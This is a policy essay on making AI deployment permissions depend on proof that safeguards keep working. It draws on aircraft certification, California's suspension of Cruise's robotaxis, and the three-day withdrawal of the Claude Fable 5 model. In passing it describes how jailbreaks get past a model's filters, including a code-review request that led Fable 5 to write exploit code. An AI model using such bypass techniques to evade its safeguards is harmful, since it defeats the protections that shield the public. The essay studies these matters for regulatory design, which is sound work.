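# AI deployment permissions that depend on verified upkeep of safeguards

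## Permissions that last only while safeguards are kept up

A deployment permission allows a developer or user to offer or use an AI system. An authority may grant it in advance, as drug regulators do with new medicines, or allow a system by default until it sees a reason to intervene. An upkeep condition makes the permission valid only while the developer shows that a named safeguard works. If the safeguard fails, or the developer can no longer show that it works, the permission narrows or stops. It returns once the developer has repaired the safeguard and shown that the repair works.

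Aircraft owners have held permissions like this for decades. The idea is newer for AI and harder to carry out, mainly because an outsider can inspect a wing more easily than a chatbot's filter.

### The safeguards of a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm an AI system can do. For example, a company may run a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on its own computers and let users reach it over the internet. The company will usually have trained the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with a nerve agent. It may add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can also monitor use, close accounts, and control access, for instance by keeping the riskiest functions for customers whose identity it has checked. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers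 that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the protections around it.

Many large developers already promise measures of this sort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published safety policies. All twelve commit to safeguards on deployment, and eleven commit to security for model weights. Nine also give conditions for halting a deployment, but as METR describes them, these apply when a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready, not when existing safeguards weaken. The companies can also rewrite these policies themselves.

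People attack these protections with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden question as a scene in a novel or splitting it into pieces that look harmless on their own. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests, so once a skilled person finds one, many unskilled people can copy it.

### Why a safeguard lapses after approval

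A safeguard lapses when the protection it actually provides falls below what the permission requires, whether or not anyone intended it. A filter that worked in March can fail in September, even though software does not physically wear out.

Often the system around the filter has changed. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, note that AI products change quickly as firms reconfigure models or feed them new data. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a classifier that catches dangerous answers from one model may miss the same content when a successor phrases it differently. An unchanged filter can also protect less when the model behind it becomes more capable, because each leak can do more harm. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, allow for growing capability in their sketch of a safety case. A safety case is a structured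 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their hypothetical developer leaves one margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software and another for further training, and must write a new case once the model outgrows those margins.

When attackers discover new jailbreaks, safeguards become less effective even though the developer has changed nothing. The old test still gives a perfect score because it contains only the old attacks. Ordinary use can also reveal gaps. Coglianese and Crum recall that the chat feature Microsoft added to its Bing search engine went off track in conversations of fifteen or more questions, a fault that a test made of single questions would miss.

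Developers also face pressure to loosen their safeguards. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer blocks requests that score above a chosen cutoff. Suppose, for illustration, that ten requests in a million are dangerous, and the classifier catches all ten but also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or a thousand for every dangerous one. The biology students and nurses among those wrongly blocked complain or switch to another provider, but the developer gets no such feedback about the ten requests it was right to block. Raising the cutoff a little stops the complaints, but it also lets some of the dangerous requests through.

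Cost pressure and staff turnover weaken safeguards more slowly. A classifier that reads every request and answer uses computing power all day, so a manager looking for savings may swap in a smaller one or have it read only a sample. The engineer who knew why a strange-looking rule was in the filter may leave, and her successor may delete it. Coglianese and Crum call the general problem "risk management decay", and it is why they want firms to keep updating their safety plans. These are reasons to expect lapses, but they don't show how common lapses are.

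### Approval, fines, liability and disclosure

A single approval before release cannot deal with any of this. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable AI models, describes approval regulation as barring a firm from marketing a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe. The report's historical example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring evidence of safety before sale.

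Approval before release works for products that are dangerous from the start, but it can't catch a filter that weakens seven months later. *Certified Safe* tries to cover this gap by having the regulator issue "instructions for continued safety" along with its approval. These are measures that the developer must keep up after release. Under an upkeep condition, the approval itself would last only as long as the developer kept up such measures.

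Other regulatory tools act at different moments. A fine penalizes a breach but leaves the product on sale. Liability makes a firm pay once somebody has been hurt, and Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, observe that liability alone sometimes fails to make firms behave as society would want, with pollution as the usual example. Disclosure rules make a firm publish what it knows, which helps only if some reader can act on the information or if embarrassment prompts the firm's managers to act. An upkeep condition stops or limits the activity when protection falls, ideally before anyone is harmed. It is also blunter than the other tools, because pulling a model over one faulty filter takes it away from everyone who was using it to write code or check their grammar.

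### The aircraft precedent

A simple example is the American airworthiness certificate, which an aircraft needs in order to fly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.181 Duration*, a standard certificate has no expiry date unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets one. It stays effective as long as the aircraft remains on the US register and the owner has maintenance, preventive maintenance and alterations done as the aviation rules prescribe. The owner must let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request, and must hand back the certificate on request if the agency suspends or revokes it.

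The same section sets different terms for other aircraft. A special flight permit lasts for the period written on it. An experimental certificate for research lasts three years unless the FAA shortens it. A light-sport certificate holds as long as the aircraft has no unsafe condition and is not likely to develop one, whereas the owner of a standard aircraft has to show that the maintenance was done. AI regulators face the same important choice between making a permission depend on proof of upkeep and making it depend on the safety of the system.

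A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.409 Inspections*, covers checking the work. Most small aircraft may fly only if they have had an annual inspection within the past twelve calendar months and an authorised person has approved them for return to service. Aircraft that carry paying passengers also need an inspection every 100 hours in service. The pilot may exceed this limit by up to ten hours, but only to reach a place that can do the inspection, and the extra hours count towards the next 100. Large aircraft follow their own inspection programmes.

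### Five parts

An upkeep condition breaks down into five parts, and the aircraft rules have all of them. The AI versions below use made-up numbers.

1. The condition is what has to stay true. For a standard aircraft, the owner has kept up the prescribed maintenance. For a language model it might be that the classifier stops requests for help in making biological weapons.
2. The indicator is the observable quantity that a regulator uses in place of the protection it cannot observe directly. Nobody can observe the safety of next month's flights, so inspectors look at wear, cracks and maintenance records. Nobody can observe every future attack on a classifier either, so testers might count how many of 1,000 trial attacks it blocks.
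3. Verification is a check that a claim about the safeguard is true, by someone other than the developer or by means the developer cannot alter. The aircraft has its authorised inspector, with the FAA free to come and look. The classifier might have outside testers who bring attacks the developer has never seen.
4. The decision rule turns the result into a verdict. Twelve months or 100 hours leaves an official nothing to weigh up. An AI rule might be that a score below 950 starts a two-week repair period, and a second low score ends it.
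5. The consequence is what the holder loses, together with reinstatement, the return of the permission and the test for it. The aircraft stays on the ground until an inspector approves it for return to service. The developer might have to switch off answers on certain biology topics, or withdraw the model, until it passes a fresh test.

A flaw in any one of the five parts can undermine the other four. An honest inspector using a poor indicator will certify the wrong thing. Without a decision rule, even a good indicator leaves people arguing over how to respond to its results while the model stays on sale.

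The aircraft comparison is limited in an important way, because aircraft wear builds up with use, predictably enough for regulators to schedule inspections, and there aren't large numbers of people looking for ways to make the aircraft fail. An AI safeguard can pass a test and be defeated by a new jailbreak the next day. Besides scheduled checks, the rule therefore needs to require a new check after certain events, such as the release of a new model version or the publication of a jailbreak.

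### Which kind of rule this is

Coglianese, a law professor, and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules specify the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules require an outcome, such as emissions below a certain level, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules require the firm to plan. American meat processors, for example, must find the points in production where contamination can get in, set a limit for each and monitor it. When a reading goes over the limit, the firm has to find and remove the cause and keep the affected meat off the market.

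Coglianese and Lazer say the choice depends largely on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome, how similar the firms are, and how stable their technology is. Prescribed means work for similar firms with settled technology, which is roughly why a maintenance schedule works for aircraft. Required outcomes work where the government can measure them. The case for management rules is strongest where neither condition holds, since the firm knows its own hazards better than any official. But a firm that knows about a hazard may not want to spend money on it. Massachusetts, for example, required firms to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans.

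Coglianese and Crum argue that AI's uses are too varied and its technology too changeable for rules that prescribe specific means, and that its harmful outputs are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They favour management rules instead, and cite evidence from other fields that such rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates rules about means from rules about ends, and rules aimed at one component of a problem from rules aimed at the whole. Under this framework, an upkeep condition is a performance rule, because the developer has to show that the safeguard works, not just that it was installed or planned. It sets an end for only one component, requiring that the classifier block the request, not that biological attacks become less common. Coglianese and Crum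 are wary of fixed standards at this level, though they accept them for well-specified risks, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks how to harm themselves. A filter against one class of request may be specific enough to qualify, but a general standard such as "the model is safe" is plainly not.

Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance rules work badly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance. He adds that these rules differ in, among other things, how close the required outcome is to the real goal and who has to prove compliance. An upkeep condition does well on proof, because a developer that cannot show its filter works loses the permission, and the regulator does not have to show that the filter failed. It does less well on closeness to the goal.

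Even honest compliance can go wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of medicine bottles. American regulators required containers that children could not open. Adults also struggled to open them, so some left the bottles open, and the risk of poisoning rose. Similarly, a chatbot filter strict enough to score very well on its test could drive impatient users to a model with almost no filter.

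A workable upkeep condition therefore probably centers on a measured outcome and adds management duties, such as retesting after every change, logging what the filter blocks, and reporting new jailbreaks. Coglianese and Crum allow for such combinations. If nobody can measure the safeguard well enough, only the duties remain, and a developer can carry those out faithfully while the filter fails to block what it should.

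## Two AI permissions withdrawn: Cruise's robotaxis and Claude Fable 5

American officials took two AI products away from the public at short notice because they doubted that the products were safe. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In 2026, the federal government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a language model it had released three days earlier. Cruise had written permits, and state regulations listed the grounds for losing them, whereas Anthropic had no permit because American companies had been free to release such models without permission.

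### California's permits for driverless cars

California's legislature opened public roads to self-driving test cars in 2012. In 2018 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began allowing cars without a human driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a trained driver in the seat, for testing without one, and for deployment, which includes selling rides to the public. A robotaxi company must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to the law firm Covington (2026).

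Under the current regulations, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A standard airworthiness certificate has no end date either, but the aircraft has to pass yearly inspections, while a robotaxi company mainly has to send reports.

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to run its commercial service around the clock. San Francisco had wanted the commission to set safety requirements before any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within days of the approval, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did neither. Instead, it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according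 to the California State Assembly paper.

### The collision and the video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before its final stop.

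Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. The video ended at the first stop, and according to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. Cruise also gave the CPUC an incomplete account. According to a staff member's declaration that the CPUC (2023) put on file, a Cruise representative said by phone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention that it had moved again and dragged the pedestrian.

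On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV said it suspended the deployment permit because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The second ground, misrepresentation, was much easier to establish. Officials only had to compare the video they saw on 3 October with the one they received ten days later. On safety, the DMV had evidence from one collision, and it wrote only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. One collision can expose a serious fault, but a regulator can't tell from it how often the fault will recur over millions of miles. A duty to give the regulator full information is therefore a useful upkeep condition in its own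 right, since an official can prove a breach without measuring how safe the product is.

### Cruise's terms for return, and what happened

The California DMV ordered Cruise not to operate commercially until it had shown that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The order contained no test, mileage or pass mark. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the DMV had given Cruise the steps for applying to get its permits back, that suspensions have no set length, and that the DMV would approve nothing until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV then had up to 21 days to hold it, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

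Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road within days (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It also recalled its vehicles and paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024), a local news site. Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* in Lincoln Daily News.

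The CPUC separately pursued Cruise for withholding information. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, and the CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had kept full information from the commission. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay the higher amount and to send collision reports. The state rejected calls for an independent investigation.

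Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors later stopped funding the service, and Cruise announced in February 2025 that the service would not return. The fine was less than 2 percent of what Cruise paid the pedestrian, so losing the permits surely hurt the company far more than the fine did. It is harder to tell how much California's order contributed to the collapse, because Cruise had also stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

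The DMV had acted against only one other company, Pony.ai, which did win a permit back. The DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Small rounding errors had made the driving software switch itself off, and Pony.ai corrected the code. By late 2022 the DMV had let it drive again, but only with a safety driver. The DMV later suspended the company once more, over a problem with its test drivers, and restored the permit again. Pony.ai could identify a specific bug and its repair, but Cruise had to convince officials that its cars would handle injured people properly and that its managers would tell the truth, neither of which it could show by correcting a line of code.

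### Why counting human takeovers told the DMV little

Before 2026, California's best-known safety statistics for self-driving cars came from disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when the self-driving system switches off because it has failed, or because safety requires a human to take control. Under the 2018 rules, every company with a testing permit had to send the DMV a yearly report listing the miles its cars had driven themselves, the disengagements, and the reasons for them.

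The DMV did not require takeover reports for cars in commercial service, so the takeover count covered only practice drives. Its rules did not require crash reports for those cars either, but federal rules did, and companies sent them to the DMV anyway.

The takeover rate was a poor indicator even for practice drives. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that it dropped the takeover reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had to report routine and precautionary takeovers along with real failures. Suppose company A tests in downtown traffic, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. Company B tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to hold back, and records 10 over the same distance. B looks ten times better, even though A may well have the safer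 cars and certainly has the more careful drivers.

A takeover count can also miss the kind of failure that injured the pedestrian in San Francisco. When a driverless car moves when it should stay still, no human takes over, so the count may not include the failure.

The new rules replaced the single count with several reports. Companies with deployment permits now have to report:

- crashes, in the format that federal regulators use, even if the federal requirement disappears;
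- immobilizations, when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it;
- system failures, which are malfunctions that stop the software from driving reliably;
- miles driven, which let the DMV turn the other counts into rates.

Companies that are still testing also report hard braking. This matters because rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to research the California State Assembly paper cites.

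The immobilization reports fill the most obvious gap in the DMV's information. Stuck robotaxis had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and news stories. In December 2025, for instance, many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. Companies also find it fairly hard to explain away a stuck car, because other drivers can see it.

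The system-failure report is weaker. Self-driving companies had asked for it to replace disengagement reports, arguing that the old rule made them report too much. That was a fair complaint, but each company now decides which takeovers followed a malfunction and which were only precautions. A car that does what its designers intended, in a situation they failed to foresee, may also not have malfunctioned. The attempt to pull over with a pedestrian underneath the car could have been an example.

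### Partial restrictions under the 2026 rules

The new rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it restrict a permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars, shrink the area where they operate, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten their hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these limits at once. A company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by sending data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift it once it is satisfied. If the DMV had had these powers in August 2023, it could have ordered Cruise to cut its fleet instead of having to negotiate the cut.

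The rules also make it riskier to withhold information. The DMV can demand video, software version numbers and a description of every similar incident. A company that doesn't answer or sends misleading information can lose its permit after 30 days' notice, and one that misrepresents the safety of its driving system can lose it immediately. Police officers can report a robotaxi's traffic violations on a standard form, so the DMV also gets information that the company doesn't control. However, the sensor recording that every car must keep only has to cover the 30 seconds before a collision. The video that Cruise left out in 2023 showed what happened afterwards, and the DMV would still have to know to request such footage.

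Much still depends on officials' judgment. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the DMV must find no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, but that the regulations don't define this phrase. The rules also require a company to get approval before it adds a vehicle model, enters a new area, changes its hours or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. They don't list new versions of the driving software, even though these can change how every car in the fleet behaves.

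### Claude Fable 5: three days on the market

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two products built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so the company offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers blocked a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

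The two products differed almost entirely in their safeguards, so Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers very strict. They blocked many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, creating what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so that an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. Fable 5's other classifiers were also strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that on the day after release, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model.

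Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

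Researchers at Amazon then found one. As Anthropic describes it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

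At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

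### Was the order arbitrary?

By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The government's reasons became public mostly through the press. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the main reason was officials' belief that the jailbreak could give Fable 5's users the hacking abilities of Mythos. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a further concern that some of Anthropic's partners with access to Mythos had links to China.

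A new filter would address only the first of these reasons, because Anthropic could repair its classifier but could not strengthen the government's computer systems.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which repeats the Axios report, supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls this decision "entirely arbitrary". It objects that officials relied on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It also objects that they used export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for, and caused disruption by acting after customers had started using the product. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment. Reddie adds the legal difficulty that export controls deal with goods,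 software and technical information that cross borders, whereas these models stay on computers in the United States and foreigners use them over the internet.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, almost no company could release a new model.

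Anthropic's best evidence on substance comes from testing other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The comparison shows that this use of the bypass produced nothing beyond the reach of less capable models, and Anthropic says that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability. However, a bypass can work on requests that its discoverers didn't try.

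Whether the safeguard had lapsed depends on its purpose, which nobody had settled before the launch. Amazon's researchers had proved a lapse if the safeguard had to stop unvetted users from finding vulnerabilities with Fable 5. If it only had to withhold the abilities that set Mythos apart, it was still working, according to Anthropic's evidence. The government could reasonably argue that it had only days to deal with a possible hacking tool and no time to write a standard. That is a good argument for a short pause, but the government still should have told the company what would end it.

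### How the two models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners. His letter did not mention Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because its main safeguard is a list of approved users, which officials can check name by name, while Fable 5 is open to anyone and depends on the filter for its safety.

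The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also increased the number of blocked requests from people doing ordinary coding and debugging, but it didn't publish a figure, so outsiders can't judge how much usefulness the company gave up for the extra protection.

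Anthropic also made promises. It said that it would:

- give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

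Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon and other companies. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

The table sets the two withdrawals against the five parts of an upkeep condition.

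| Part | Cruise, 2023 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Cars safe for the public, and truthful safety information | None in writing. Officials feared that users could get past the filter to Mythos-level hacking |
| Indicator | No routine measure for cars in service. The DMV relied on one collision | None agreed beforehand. Officials relied on Amazon's demonstration |
| Verification | Video from Cruise, which another agency's information showed to be incomplete | Amazon's report, then government tests that Anthropic described in public |
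| Decision rule | The DMV's judgment, on grounds listed in regulations | Officials' judgment, with no published threshold |
| Consequence and reinstatement | Loss of both driverless permits until Cruise corrected the deficiencies. They never came back | Loss of access for all users. Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a new classifier and a set of promises |

In both cases the authority learned of the problem from a third party, not from its own monitoring or the company. For Cruise the source was another agency, and for Fable 5 it was a business partner of Anthropic's that also builds AI. A regulator cannot count on either source.

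### What the return of Fable 5 tested

The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, not jailbreaks that nobody had reported yet. Blocking that technique was a sensible repair, much like Pony.ai's code fix.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could have provided broader evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging because CAISI is outside the company, but the statement comes from Anthropic, which gave no scores and did not describe the attacks. As Anthropic words it, the praise also covers the safeguards in place when the government issued its order, so it can't explain why Fable 5 was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. The repair of the known bypass, the promises and two weeks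 of negotiation explain the change better. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say what standard the model had met.

Anthropic's plans for checking Fable 5 afterwards were limited. Its promise of early testing applies to future models. For Fable 5, the company promised to report significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, but its published commitments include no date for a retest and no score below which access would stop again. Anthropic also said it would keep adjusting the new classifier to block fewer harmless requests, but it did not promise a new outside test before using an adjusted version.

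## Laws and voluntary schemes that attach conditions to AI deployment

In December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States automatically took a chatbot off the market when its developer could no longer show that its safeguards worked. The EU came closest, because the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market and developers who follow its code of practice have to keep their safety reports up to date. The US federal government has held models back without publishing any conditions. California has written conditions into law but has not given any official the power to hold a model back.

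Most other countries probably have less. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. China, for example, sets numerical tests for chatbots.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from "high-risk" systems built for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks their models pose.

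The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand access to a model and either test it itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the test raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

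Before taking these steps, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer commitments. The Commission can then make them binding. Anthropic also made commitments to the US government before Fable 5 came back, but those were not made binding.

The Act gives little detail on how to keep a safeguard working once a model is on sale. The voluntary Code of Practice gives more, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which quotes the Code. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, with their argument for why its risks are acceptable, and update the report when the argument no longer holds. OpenAI considers at least every six months whether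 the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new integration makes it riskier.

This is an indirect upkeep duty, because the developer has to keep current an argument that it writes itself. A filter could weaken in March without the AI Office hearing of it until September. Even then, an out-of-date report wouldn't automatically suspend the model. The Commission would have to open a case, and it hasn't held its powers long enough for anyone to know how quickly it would act.

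The rules for high-risk systems contain something much closer to an airworthiness certificate. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products, certifies the system for at most four or five years, depending on the system's type. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

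The EU's rules on suspending certificates cover few AI systems, because most providers in fields such as hiring, education and credit may assess their own systems and therefore hold no certificate. The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Voluntary federal review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a pre-release review in which developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days, so that officials can look for cybersecurity and other national security risks. The order expressly creates no licence or clearance requirement, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analysis. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to design the review,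 and that the White House later said it would keep the result secret.

Formally, then, a developer can decline, but OpenAI found this difficult with its model GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that the government asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of partners at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". The restricted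 stage lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy.

OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the Commerce Department had just used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. According to the Mondaq article, the department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product without a general rule. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best model this way will probably feel it has to comply with a request from the same department.

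Approving customers one by one limits who can misuse a model, as it did with Mythos 5. But it doesn't test whether the model's filter works, and the government hasn't published how it chose the approved organisations. Cooperating also didn't protect Anthropic from later action. The Decoder reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. A developer in this position can't tell in advance which safeguard it has to maintain, or prove afterwards that it did.

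De Mooy accepts that reviewing these models is reasonable in principle and suggests a way to keep part of the process secret. American export rules for encryption specified the key lengths at which they applied, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could similarly publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers would then at least know when the rules apply to them, but they still wouldn't know what score they need. The government could publish that score too without revealing any questions.

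Trump signed the White House accord of September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If an auditor finds that a company's filter has failed, the accord does not make it illegal for the company to keep selling the model.

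### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially changed one, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a model off the market.

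*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules. This is sensible when nobody knows yet which rules work, but it means SB 53 enforces whatever conditions developers currently set for themselves. A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

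New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' legislature passed SB 315 shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By August, three states had enacted laws requiring safety frameworks, according to a policy blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

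*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

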